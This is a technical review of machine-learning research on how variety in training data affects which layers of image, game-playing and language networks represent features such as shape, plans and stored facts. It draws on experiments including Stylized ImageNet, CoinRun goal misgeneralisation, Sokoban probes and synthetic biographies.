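So the choice of attribute does affect which layers are invariant. But Quiroga and colleagues usually tested a network on the same alterations it was trained on. A network trained and tested on rotations could differ from one trained and tested on shifts simply because rotating a picture changes the activations differently than shifting it does. Testing both networks on both alterations would isolate the effect of training.

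### Photographs with random textures

The closest thing to a direct test of the location claim uses Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which a program repaints each photograph in an unrelated texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) introduced the dataset and showed that ordinary networks rely heavily on texture. For example, an ordinary ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" as its most likely answer for an image of a cat with elephant skin. After training on Stylized ImageNet, the same architecture relied mainly on shape.

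Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, compared the layers of networks trained on the two collections. They made pairs of pictures that share a shape but not a texture, by repainting one photograph twice, and pairs that share a texture but not a shape. For each neuron i they computed the correlation between its activations for the two members of a pair,

ρ_i = Cov(z_i, z_i′) / √(Var(z_i) Var(z_i′)),

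and converted the sums of these correlations into estimated shares of each layer devoted to shape, to texture and to everything else. The table shows these shares in per cent for several layers.

| Network and layer | Shape, ordinary photographs | Shape, random textures | Texture, ordinary photographs | Texture, random textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, stage 1 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 42.2 | 42.2 |
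| ResNet-50, stage 2 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 40.2 | 40.6 |
| ResNet-50, stage 3 | 14.6 | 14.8 | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| ResNet-50, stage 4 | 15.3 | **17.7** | 37.9 | **34.7** |
| ResNet-50, stage 5 | 17.0 | **26.2** | 33.8 | **23.3** |
| AlexNet, convolutional 1 | 17.0 | 16.6 | 35.0 | 35.3 |
| AlexNet, convolutional 2 | 20.7 | 21.1 | 27.2 | 27.7 |
| AlexNet, convolutional 3 | 20.6 | **23.9** | 27.0 | **23.2** |
| AlexNet, convolutional 5 | 21.3 | **25.2** | 24.5 | **21.0** |
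| AlexNet, last pooling step | 21.7 | **25.4** | 23.8 | **20.9** |
| AlexNet, fully connected 2 | 18.0 | **26.0** | 30.6 | **21.5** |

Texture is usually considered a lower-level attribute than shape, and its share is largest in the first layers. Yet randomising texture left those layers almost unchanged. The effects began at stage 4 in ResNet-50 and at the third convolutional layer in AlexNet, and they were largest near the output. If an attribute's level simply matched the layer it affects, the first layers would have changed most. The results fit the distinction between ignored and reported attributes much better, because random textures carry no information about the class, so the later layers come to represent texture less and shape more.

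The peak for shape did move in AlexNet, from the last pooling step to the second fully connected layer. The location claim predicts this kind of shift, since the architecture was the same. But after training on random textures, the shape share was nearly flat from the fourth convolutional layer onwards, between 24.5% and 26.0%, so the exact position of its peak means little. The more important change is that shape no longer declined after the last pooling step. In ResNet-50, the peak was at stage 5 in both cases.

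Other evidence suggests that ordinary networks also extract shape and then lose it. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) probed an AlexNet trained on ordinary photographs and could decode shape more accurately than texture throughout the convolutional layers (77.9% against 65.6%). Accuracy for shape then fell through the fully connected layers. Training on random textures may therefore mainly preserve shape information that later layers would otherwise lose, much as augmentation and extra classes preserve general visual information.

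Islam and colleagues' measure has two weaknesses. Two repainted versions of one photograph share their layout as well as their object outlines, so the measure counts layout as shape. The shares must also add up to 100%, so a fall in the texture share can raise the shape share even if the shape neurons stay the same. A separate test makes it unlikely that the increase in the shape share is only an artefact. Islam and colleagues trained a small network to draw the outlines of objects from ResNet-50's last layer. On repainted pictures, the overlap with the true outlines was 60.3% when ResNet-50 had been trained on random textures and 45.7% after ordinary training.

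The order of training may matter too. Islam and colleagues examined a ResNet-50 trained first on both collections together and then only on ordinary photographs. Its shape share at stage 4 was 17.7%, the same as in the network trained on random textures alone. At stage 5 it was 18.4%, close to the 17.0% of an ordinary network. The last layers may therefore reflect the most recent training data, while slightly earlier ones keep traces of older data.

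Nobody in these studies trained a network on the repainted photographs to name the texture instead of the object. The pictures would vary in the same way, so if the level of variation decides which layers change, the same layers should still gain information about shape and lose information about texture. Hermann and Lampinen's results suggest that texture would instead stay easy to read from the layers all the way to the output.

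### How many combinations a network needs

Data can contain many values of each attribute but few combinations of attributes. Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on pictures in which shape and colour always went together, so that every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange. Either attribute was enough to give the right answer. AlexNet learned to represent colour almost perfectly, but at the last pooling step and the first fully connected layer, shape became harder to read than in an untrained copy. Both attributes varied, so the diversity hypothesis seems to fail if diversity means the number of values. The result fits the hypothesis if diversity means the number of combinations, because each shape came in only one colour.

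Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained ResNet-50 to name two attributes at once, such as colour and shape, and systematically varied the number of combinations in the training set. If each attribute has n values, there are n² combinations, and the training set includes k combinations for each value. With ten colours, ten shapes and k = 3, the network trains on 30 of the 100 combinations and is tested on the other 70.

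They used three measures of the network's final features, the activations from which it computes its answers. Decodability is the accuracy of a linear probe trained on all combinations, including those that were missing from the network's own training. It shows whether the information is present. Linearity tests whether each attribute makes its own fixed contribution, so that

activations(red square) ≈ u(red) + u(square).

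The score is R², here the share of the activations' variance that these sums reproduce, and 1 means the sums are exact. The third measure is the average cosine between the vectors for one attribute and those for the other. A value near 0 means they are nearly at right angles, so changing the colour barely moves the activations in the directions that represent shape.

| Share of combinations in training | Probe accuracy | Structure of the features | Accuracy on new combinations |
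|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | Entangled | About chance |
| 25% to 75% | About 100% | Linearity begins to emerge | 60% to 80% |
| 75% to 100% | About 100% | R² above 0.8, cosine below 0.1 | Above 90% on most datasets |

The boundaries are approximate, and Uselis and colleagues give slightly different ones in their summary. They also chose the best version of each network by its results on the test combinations, which makes the last column optimistic. The gap between the two thresholds is still large. A probe can read a concept once the network has trained on about a quarter of the combinations, but "red" adds nearly the same vector to every shape only after the network has trained on at least three quarters. That consistency is closer to what makes a feature clean than a probe's success is, so studies that rely on probes may underestimate how much variation clean features require.

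Adding more pictures of the same combinations helped much less. With three values per attribute and one combination for each, accuracy was still 60% to 80% lower on new combinations than on familiar ones when the number of pictures rose from 7,500 to 30,000. The drop in accuracy also depended on the attribute. With two combinations for each of three values, accuracy fell by only 3% for the orientation of one set of shapes but by about 78% for handwritten digits.

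Uselis and colleagues prove that linear structure would make most combinations unnecessary. If the contributions add up exactly, then

blue square = blue circle − red circle + red square,

where each name stands for the activations it produces. Chaining such steps together gives every missing combination from just two per value, provided that the vectors are sufficiently independent. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 combinations would be enough. But the networks that they trained from scratch developed this structure only after training on most of the combinations, when few were left to infer. The experiment is good evidence for a version of the existence claim in which combinations are what counts. It does not test the location claim, because all three measures apply to the final features.

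### Learned equally well, represented unequally

Attributes can differ greatly in how prominent they are in a network, even when they vary equally and the network outputs them equally well. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network on strings of 32 ones and zeros to output an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly. They then measured how much of the variance in the last layer before the output each feature predicted.

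The easy feature explained far more variance than the hard one. Its share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, while the network was learning the hard feature. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Low explained variance in a layer is therefore poor evidence that the network has not learned a concept or does not use it.

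Architecture can change which attribute a network represents most strongly. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to name colour, texture and shape together, then measured how much variance each attribute explained in the last pooling step and the layer before the output. Colour was the easiest attribute to learn and shape the hardest. Colour explained the most variance in plain convolutional networks, but shape explained the most in ResNets, which have connections that skip layers. The difference was smaller in the layer before the output. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that skip connections may favour attributes that extend over a large area. When each picture contained three objects, however, both designs represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

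The number of values an attribute can take also affected how prominent it was near the output. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers to answer questions about generated English sentences. Just before the output, the identity of a noun, which had many possible values, explained much more variance than whether it was singular or plural. They think this is because each possible answer has its own output neuron. Earlier in the network, at the end of the encoder, which processes the input, the more abstract property of sentence structure dominated instead.

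## Do other game-playing networks show the same pattern?

Few studies of agents trained by reinforcement learning both change what varies in training and examine more than one layer. A study of simulated robot arms comes closest to a second test of the diversity hypothesis. In that study, randomised colours affected every layer, and no layer was consistently affected most. Other researchers either changed the variation but observed only behaviour, or compared layers without changing the variation.

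### Robot arms in changing colours

In robotics, domain randomisation means varying the appearance or physics of a simulation so that an agent trained in it can also work in the real world. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, trained simulated robot arms to reach a red ball. For half of the agents, the colours and textures of every surface except the ball changed at every timestep. The other half trained with the simulator's standard colours. The ball's position varied for all the agents, so the two halves differed only in low-level visual variation. Hilton and colleagues had tried something similar with generated artwork in CoinRun.

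The study used two robots, Fetch and Jaco. Some agents received only a 64-by-64-pixel camera image, and others also received readings from the robot's joints. There were five networks for each combination of conditions, 40 in total. Each network has two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer, a memory layer that carries information from earlier timesteps, and an output layer.

Feature visualisation worked better here than on the CoinRun network, where it had produced only clouds of colour beyond the first layer. Agents trained on standard colours had simple, colourful filters in both convolutional layers. In agents trained on randomised colours, the first layer's filters looked more like edge detectors, and the second layer's resembled the red ball surrounded by blue-green.

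Dai and colleagues also measured how orderly the filters were. They computed the share p_i of a filter's power at each spatial frequency i, and then the entropy

H = −Σ p_i log p_i.

H measures how evenly a filter spreads its power over all frequencies, so it is high for random filters and low for filters that detect stripes or edges. Randomised colours lowered H in both layers, but much more in the first. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), the two groups of agents differed by 0.251 in the first layer and 0.044 in the second. The location claim would predict this for low-level variation. But the overall size of the filters' weights changed more in the second layer (0.285) than in the first (0.072), so which layer changed more depends on the measure.

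A third measure covers more of the network. Dai and colleagues tested the agents under altered conditions, such as dim light, a noisy camera or a second ball of another colour, and projected each layer's activations onto two dimensions. They then measured how thoroughly the conditions mix, with a score called entanglement:

E = average over n of log [Σ_b exp(−d(n,b)²/T) / Σ_a exp(−d(n,a)²/T)].

Here d is the distance between two projected points, and T sets how quickly a point's influence fades with distance. The upper sum covers all points b other than n, and the lower sum covers only the points a from the same condition as n. E is near 0 if each point's neighbours all come from its own condition. A higher score means the layer is closer to invariant to the changes. The table shows the scores for agents trained on standard colours, then for agents trained on randomised colours. The largest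 rise in each row is in bold.

| Agent | First convolutional layer | Second convolutional layer | Fully connected layer | Memory layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, camera only | 0.11 → 0.23 | 0.30 → 0.38 | 0.56 → 0.62 | **0.68 → 0.92** |
| Fetch, camera and joints | 0.12 → 0.24 | 0.30 → 0.41 | 0.45 → 0.58 | **0.45 → 1.15** |
| Jaco, camera only | **0.14 → 0.41** | 0.29 → 0.37 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.68 → 0.73 |

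For Jaco agents with joint readings, the largest rise was in the fully connected layer, from 0.43 to 1.21. The first layer showed the largest rise in only one of the four comparisons, but it should have done so in all four if low-level variation mainly affected early layers. Two-dimensional projections can distort distances, and Dai and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, so the small differences may mean little.

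The first layer did change, though, whereas random textures had left the first layers of Islam and colleagues' ResNet-50 almost unchanged. This may be because the robot networks have only two convolutional layers, which leaves little room to deal with colour after the first.

Training on randomised colours also made agents rely more on the memory layer, the last one before the output. Dai and colleagues held the layer's state constant and measured how often the arm still reached the ball. This reduced the success rate of camera-only Fetch agents from 98.3% to 65.8% if they had trained on randomised colours, but only from 100% to 98.8% if they had trained on standard ones. Remembering where the ball was may help when the colours around it keep changing. However, training the layer seems to have been largely unnecessary. Its weights changed noticeably, but nearly all agents still performed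 well when Dai and colleagues reset those weights to their random starting values.

The study gives the existence claim modest support, because the filters became more orderly when the colours varied. But nobody scored how readable the filters were. The variation also hurt performance, as camera-only Jaco agents trained on randomised colours reached the ball only 65% of the time when tested with the standard colours.

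### A coin that never moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels of the game CoinRun with the coin always at the far right, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

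An agent can still collect a displaced coin by running into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests the small difference could come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since that agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

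Going to the coin and going right earned the same reward on the training levels, so nothing in training pushed the agents to treat the coin as the goal. The agents learned to get past obstacles from the varied layouts, but Langosco and colleagues write that "diversity of a different sort is needed" for them to learn the goal.

They added the missing variation by placing the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. The failure therefore depended on whether the coin's position varied independently of the end of the level, and a small amount of this variation reduced it when a large amount of other variation had not.

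Agents needed more variation in training in a maze game, where they look for a piece of cheese. The researchers first kept the cheese in the top right corner, then placed it at random in larger and larger regions around that corner. Agents continued to rely on the location until the region was quite large.

Two visual properties can be correlated in the same way. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents went to the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had identified the goal equally well during training, so the training data did not determine which one the agents would follow.

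These results also cast doubt on the coin feature that Hilton and colleagues found in layer 2b. Langosco and colleagues compared value estimates for 950 images with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also tested the network that Hilton and colleagues had published, and it ignored displaced coins too. When they extracted features from play with randomly placed coins, several features mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings, but they considered this result inconclusive.

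If this holds up, the coin feature may have looked clean only because coins always appeared in the same place. Researchers who judge a feature on ordinary levels cannot tell whether it detects coins anywhere or only coins beside the final wall. The readability ratings in the original CoinRun experiment have this weakness, because the coin stayed at the end of the level no matter how many levels were used.

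An agent's choice of action and its value estimate can also depend on different things. When Langosco and colleagues made the final wall passable, the agent kept going right and passed through it all 114 times it got there. Yet its value estimate was highest just before the wall. Both outputs draw on the same convolutional layers, so a feature in those layers may affect one output but not the other.

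Langosco and colleagues did not compare layers, so their experiments don't show whether moving the coin produces a cleaner coin feature, or in which layer. Their agents would suit such a test because they differ in how often the coin moved during training. A researcher could extract coin features from every layer of each agent and score them on levels where the coin has been moved. If the existence claim is right, the features should become cleaner as the share of training levels with randomly placed coins increases.

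Researchers don't yet know how often a property that stays fixed in training causes this kind of failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) proposes measuring this by varying such properties at test time and counting the failures. The paper notes that its own examples are weak evidence of how common the failure is, because the researchers designed many of them to fail.

### New rules as well as new levels

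CoinRun agents cannot show what happens when a game's rules vary. *WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of puzzles whose rules do vary. A language model receives a grid as text and must draw a path that obeys hidden rules, which it has to discover by trial and error. The training set has 22 games, each with many levels. Some test games combine the training rules in new ways, and others use rules that do not occur in training.

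Reinforcement learning on these games raised the score of Qwen3.8-27B, a language model, from 2.1 to 5.4 on 17 private games with new rules. The score is based on how many levels the model solves and how many actions it takes compared with human players, and 100 is roughly human efficiency. The model also improved on new combinations of the training rules. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, did not improve.

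The design separates variety of puzzle levels from variety of rules, but the scores measure only behaviour. A model could do better on new rules because it formed a feature for some general property of rules, or because it learned to test its guesses more systematically. To use the puzzles to test the claim about layers, someone would have to train one copy of a model on many levels with few rules and another on few levels with many rules, then compare their layers.

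### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Other researchers have mapped concepts to layers in agents trained on one kind of data. These maps can show where a concept is readable, but they are very weak evidence of why it is readable there. If a plan is clearest in the second of three layers, the cause could be the variety of the game levels, the network's design or the order in which the network has to work things out. These studies have no second training set to compare.

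*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed map. It studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. Planning helps because a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent's network has three main layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 activations for every square of the board.

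Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the character will next step onto it, and the direction in which the character will next push a box off it. The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe could achieve high accuracy by always giving that answer. They therefore computed a score for each possible answer,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

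and averaged the five scores. For the answer "left", P is the share of the probe's "left" predictions that are correct, and R is the share of true "left" squares that the probe finds. A perfect probe scores 1.

They also built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the activations by adding the probes' directions to steer the agent onto the long route. The table gives the averaged F1 scores and the percentage of levels in which the edit succeeded. The baseline for the F1 scores is a probe on the raw board, and the baseline for the edits is the range of results from random directions.

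| Layer | Character's moves, F1 | Box pushes, F1 | Character takes long route | Box takes long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.23 | 0.25 | 28–34% | 4–32% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| 2 | **0.86** | **0.93** | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 | **98.8%** | **80.6%** |

All three layers contain the plan, and the agent uses it. The probes work best at layer 2 and the edits at layer 3, a mismatch that Wang and colleagues also found for emotions. The best layer for reading the plan also depends on the probe. When Bush and colleagues gave the probes a three-by-three patch of squares, layer 3 became the best layer for the character's moves, and scores at the three layers differed by only about 0.01 for either concept. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network refines its plan from layer to layer, in which case no single layer holds it.

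Bush and colleagues found readable plans in a Sokoban agent, but Hilton and colleagues could not decipher the high-level features of their CoinRun network. This may be because Sokoban varies more at that level, but it could also be because the methods differ. Bush and colleagues chose the concepts in advance and trained probes to find them, whereas Hilton and colleagues extracted features first and then tried to name them. A probe might find plans in CoinRun agents as well.

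### The same puzzle in other networks

Bush and colleagues also trained networks with other designs on Sokoban. In one with nine layers and a single pass per timestep, the character's moves could be read reliably only from layers 8 and 9, and box pushes only from layers 6 to 8. In a residual network with 24 blocks, probes for box pushes improved until about block 10, and probes for the character's moves improved until about block 16.

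Both networks learned the same game by the same training method, although the nine-layer network trained for less time. Variation in the levels therefore cannot explain why box pushes were clearest about 40% of the way through one network and in the last third of the other. The network's design changed where they were clearest, as it did in CoinRun.

The order of the two concepts was more stable. In both networks, box pushes became readable before the character's moves. Bush and colleagues suggest that the residual network first computes how the boxes should move and then derives the character's moves from that. That would explain the order without reference to how much either concept varies.

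Changing the game affected which concept probes could read from the network. Bush and colleagues trained a network of the original three-layer design on Mini PacMan, in which the character eats food in random mazes while ghosts chase it. They found little sign that the network represented the character's moves over the rest of the game, but their probes could predict which squares it would visit in the next 16 timesteps. Long plans are probably of little use when ghosts may interrupt them. This fits Hilton and colleagues' condition that a feature must be useful, but the two games differ in too many ways to attribute the result to variation in the training data. Bush and colleagues also call these results preliminary.

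### Clusters, chess and Othello

*Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2024) found that agents playing Procgen games, the collection that includes CoinRun, can group similar situations together. The researchers added a module that compresses an agent's features to two dimensions and sorts them into clusters during training. Fifteen people watched clips from each cluster in three games and rated, from 1 to 5, statements about how interpretable the clusters were. The average rating was above 4 for every statement about two of the games, but not for two of the statements about the third, FruitBot.

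The layouts differ from level to level, so identical screens alone cannot explain the clusters. But the module makes the clusters denser, and a standard CoinRun agent without the module showed no clear clusters. Zhang and colleagues examined one set of features and did not change how much the levels varied, so their study cannot test either claim about variation.

Bush and colleagues relate their findings to earlier work on board games, which found linearly readable concepts in the chess program AlphaZero and in transformers trained on Othello. Mapping which layers hold these concepts has the same limit as the Sokoban results, because one network trained on one kind of game can't show whether the concepts would move to other layers if the training data varied at a different level.

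Othello would suit a controlled comparison, because a researcher can train one copy of a transformer on random legal games and another on games between strong players. The rules and the network would be the same, but random play reaches many positions that good players avoid. The researcher could then use the same test positions to probe every layer of both copies for the state of the board.

Even then, the training sets would have to be the same size, since random games are available in unlimited numbers. The kind of game also changes what the network has to learn. Predicting a random move only requires identifying the legal moves, but predicting a strong player's move also requires some grasp of strategy. If the board state were clearest in different layers of the two copies, the cause could be the variety of positions or how the network uses them. Random games with a restricted set of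 openings would help to separate these explanations, since they would reduce the variety without adding strategy.

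## Does rewording the training text change where a language model stores facts?

Random and expert Othello games differ in what a network must predict as well as in how varied they are. Text allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can state the same facts in one wording or in many. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on both kinds of text. A linear probe could read facts about a person from the model's activations at the person's name when the text varied, but it mostly failed when each person had only one fixed text, even though the model could recite that text. This shows that variation moved the facts to a different position in the text, but not that it moved them to a different layer. Only a few other studies connect the form of the text to layers.

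### A hundred thousand invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a degree subject, an employer and a city of work. A program drew these facts at random, except for the city of work, which was the city of the employer's headquarters. It then wrote six sentences about each person, one per fact, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied Communications at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. Only the first sentence gives her full name, and the later ones call her "she".

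Because the facts are random, a model can't infer Anya's employer from her name. If it names the employer correctly more often than chance, it must have stored the fact.

In the basic condition, each person has one biography, and its six sentences always come in the same order. Allen-Zhu and Li varied this by writing several biographies of each person with different templates, shuffling the sentences, and replacing pronouns with the person's full name. They trained a new 12-layer transformer with 124 million parameters on each version of the data, using only biographies. Every model was trained for the same length of time, equivalent to about 540 passes through the basic set. A model with five biographies of Anya was therefore trained on text about her roughly as often as a model with one, so the comparison separates the effect of variety from that of quantity.

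After this pretraining, they fine-tuned each model on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?". They then asked the same questions about the other half and counted only exact answers as correct.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, standard order | 9.7% |
| One, random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, standard order | 41% |
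| One wording in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | **96.6%** |

The model trained on one biography per person had memorised the text. While reading a biography, it predicted the first piece of each fact with more than 99% accuracy. Yet it could answer few questions about those facts. Its accuracy was 33% on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, and must have averaged about 5% on the other five facts. A larger model trained for 1,350 passes also failed.

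Shuffling the sentences helped more than rewording them, but it did not help when each person had only one biography. In that case, the sentence order differed from person to person, which made the training set as a whole more varied than the basic one, but the text about any one person stayed the same. A version of the diversity hypothesis that counts variety across the whole training set would wrongly predict that this shuffling helps.

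### Stopping partway through a biography

To find out what the models had learned, Allen-Zhu and Li froze them and trained probes on their activations. A transformer produces a separate list of activations for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer. Their position probe works as follows:

1. Feed a biography into the model and stop just before one of the six facts, for instance after "was born on".
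2. Take the last layer's activations at that point.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict one of the six facts from them, including facts that the biography has not yet mentioned.
4. Repeat this for every stopping point and every fact, which gives up to 36 combinations.

The probe also makes a small trainable adjustment to the model's input layer, so Allen-Zhu and Li call it nearly linear.

Anya's degree subject comes fourth in the standard order. The table shows how often, at three stopping points, the probe correctly predicts the first token of a person's subject. Always guessing the most common answer would score 4.0%.

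| Stopping point | One biography | Five wordings, standard order | Five wordings, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second fact (birth city) | 4.6% | 60.1% | 100% |
| Before the third fact (university) | 5.4% | 76.1% | 100% |
| Before the fourth fact (subject) | 99.9% | 99.5% | 100% |

The facts in brackets apply to the standard order. In the model trained on one biography per person, the probe can't find "Communications" after Anya's name, birth date or birth city. It succeeds only just before the word "Communications" itself. In the model trained on shuffled rewordings, the probe can find the subject before the biography states any fact. Rewording without shuffling has a partial effect, and the probe finds the subject more easily as the biography goes on.

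Some intermediate results are uneven. The probe for birth city, applied before the first fact, scored 5.9% with one biography, 70.7% with two wordings in the standard order, and 44.6% with five. The contrast between no variation and heavy variation is much more reliable than the ranking of the conditions in between.

Repeating the name also had a large effect, even though it adds no variety. With one biography per person in the standard order, replacing the pronouns with the full name raised the probe's accuracy for the employer from 1.2% to 53.1% at the second stopping point. With two wordings and repeated names, accuracy was 99.6% at the first stopping point, even without shuffling the sentences. So a fact can become readable early partly because the name is near it in the training text.

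### Reading facts from the name alone

Even at the position probe's first stopping point, the model has read a phrase such as "was born on" as well as the name, and Allen-Zhu and Li noticed that such phrases could make a fact easier to read from the activations. Their name probe removes this help by giving the model only "Anya Briar Forger" between a start marker and an end marker. A linear classifier then predicts her facts from the last layer's activations at the end marker. This probe also adjusts the input layer slightly.

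This probe would usually miss that Anya studied Communications if the model was trained on one biography per person, but would usually find it if the model was trained on five shuffled rewordings. Across the conditions, the probe's accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on questions. This makes sense because a question contains the name but none of the sentences that preceded the answer in training.

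A fixed text leads to this failure, perhaps because birth date and city together identify almost everyone. The invented facts draw on 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, which gives about 13.4 million combinations for 100,000 people. If the date and city always come before the employer, a model can learn that someone born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton works for Meta without connecting Meta to Anya's name. Both connections predict the training text equally well.

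Shuffling sometimes puts the employer first, so the model must predict it from the name alone, without the date and city. Rewording changes the phrases but leaves the date and city before the employer, which would explain why it helped less.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested this idea by shuffling the biographies in pairs, so that the university, for example, always came before the field of study. The probe was then much better at predicting the field of study once the biography mentioned the university, even when the wording varied moderately. Variation seems to work here by making shortcuts unreliable, as Hilton and colleagues proposed for CoinRun.

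### Help from other people's biographies

A person's facts can become readable from their name even if the text about that person never varies. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" to the training data, each with five reworded and shuffled biographies. The original people still had one biography each, in random order. After fine-tuning on questions about the celebrities, the model answered 86.8% of questions about the original people correctly, up from 4.4%. With more natural biographies written by the language model Llama, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. In both probes, the original people's facts had become more directly readable from their names.

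Adding text from Wikipedia and books instead of celebrity biographies did not solve the problem. The gain was also smaller when the celebrities' biographies were formatted differently from the others, for example with shuffled sentences when the others had a fixed order. The model seems to learn a way of storing biographical facts from the varied examples and then apply it to similar text.

This supports a modified form of the existence claim. Variation makes facts readable at the name, but not every fact has to be varied. The number of times one person's biography was reworded would therefore be a poor predictor of whether a probe can find that person's facts.

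Questions in the training data can have a similar effect. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, although each person had only one biography. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) compared such mixing with training on biographies first and questions afterwards. They fine-tuned three existing models with 2.8 to 4 billion parameters on the same biographies and questions, and mixing improved accuracy on new questions by more than 38 percentage points.

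They also cut the biographies down to the name and the phrase that introduces a fact, then measured how much of a classifier's accuracy remained. For occupation in Llama, 81.6% of the accuracy remained after mixed training and 47.8% after training in two stages. The order of training can therefore change which words a fact depends on, even if the training text stays the same.

### A position is not a layer

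A transformer's activations form a grid, with tokens along one side and layers along the other. Allen-Zhu and Li found that variation in the training text moves a fact from the words just before it back to the name. But both of their probes read only the last layer, so their study provides almost no evidence on whether the level of variation decides which layer holds a fact.

In the model trained on one biography per person, facts could be present at the person's name in a middle layer and disappear before the last layer, as shape information did in some image networks. Fine-tuning the whole network did not enable the model to answer questions about these facts, which makes this less likely. Running the name probe on all 12 layers would show whether it happens. If the location claim is right, the layer where the facts are easiest to read should also differ between models trained on different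 kinds of variation.

Later studies of invented biographies have mostly treated variation as a requirement, not as something to test. The 2025 instalment of *Physics of Language Models* describes each person in randomly chosen sentences each time they appear, so that models store the facts and don't just memorise templates. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues did test variation in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), and found that shuffling the sentences was crucial and that some variety of wording was needed too.

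Zucchet and colleagues also examined the layers of an eight-layer model during training. Its accuracy on individual people's facts stayed near zero for a while, and the length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During the plateau, the model learned to attend to the name just before stating a fact. This fits an account from earlier research, in which the first attention layer gathers the parts of a name, the feedforward layers look up the person's facts, and the last attention layer passes on the one needed. But the layer-by-layer results describe attention in models trained on varied text, so without the same results for fixed text, they can't show whether variation moves the lookup to another layer.

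Variation can help even when a model has no other layer in which to store a fact. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained small transformers on 100 artificial facts, each a pair of tokens placed in a longer random sequence that followed one of ten templates. They varied how many templates each fact appeared in, from one to nine, while keeping the frequency of every fact about the same. They then tested the facts in templates where the model had never seen them.

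Models that had seen each fact in only one or two templates usually failed this test when the position of the facts differed between templates. When the position was always the same, low variety only slowed learning slightly. High variety also slowed learning, as models with medium variety did best after 3,000 training steps and those with the most variety caught up only later. The random hierarchy model in the synthetic experiments showed a similar trade-off, since more versions of a feature required more training examples.

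Most of these experiments used four-layer models, but Behnia and colleagues reproduced the effects with one layer. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a one-layer model answers questions about stored facts better if pretraining presented each fact in more ways. The benefit of variation therefore doesn't depend on moving facts between layers.

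Behnia and colleagues also tried to find which part of the four-layer network caused the poor recall. They copied components from a model trained on high-variety text into a new model, held them fixed, and trained the rest on low-variety text. Recall of facts improved only when they transplanted the output layer together with either the input embeddings or the attention patterns. This identifies the types of component involved but not which of the four layers matters, because they transplanted the attention patterns of all four at once.

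### Changing the text and testing the layers

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, come closest to testing whether the form of the text changes which layer stores a fact. They fine-tuned existing models on invented facts, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion. One set of texts stated each fact directly in ten wordings, while the other only implied it. For example, an indirect passage might assign different colours to three cities and then give the colour of Andoria's capital, so that the reader has to work out which city it is.

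LLaMA 3 8B answered every simple question correctly whether it was trained on direct or indirect statements. But after training on direct statements, it scored only 58.2% on multiple-choice questions and 38.8% on questions that combine two facts, compared with 98.8% and 92.5% after training on indirect ones. Models trained on direct statements also gave the right city about the same probability whether the sentence said that it "is" or "is not" the capital, so they had learned which words go together more than the fact itself.

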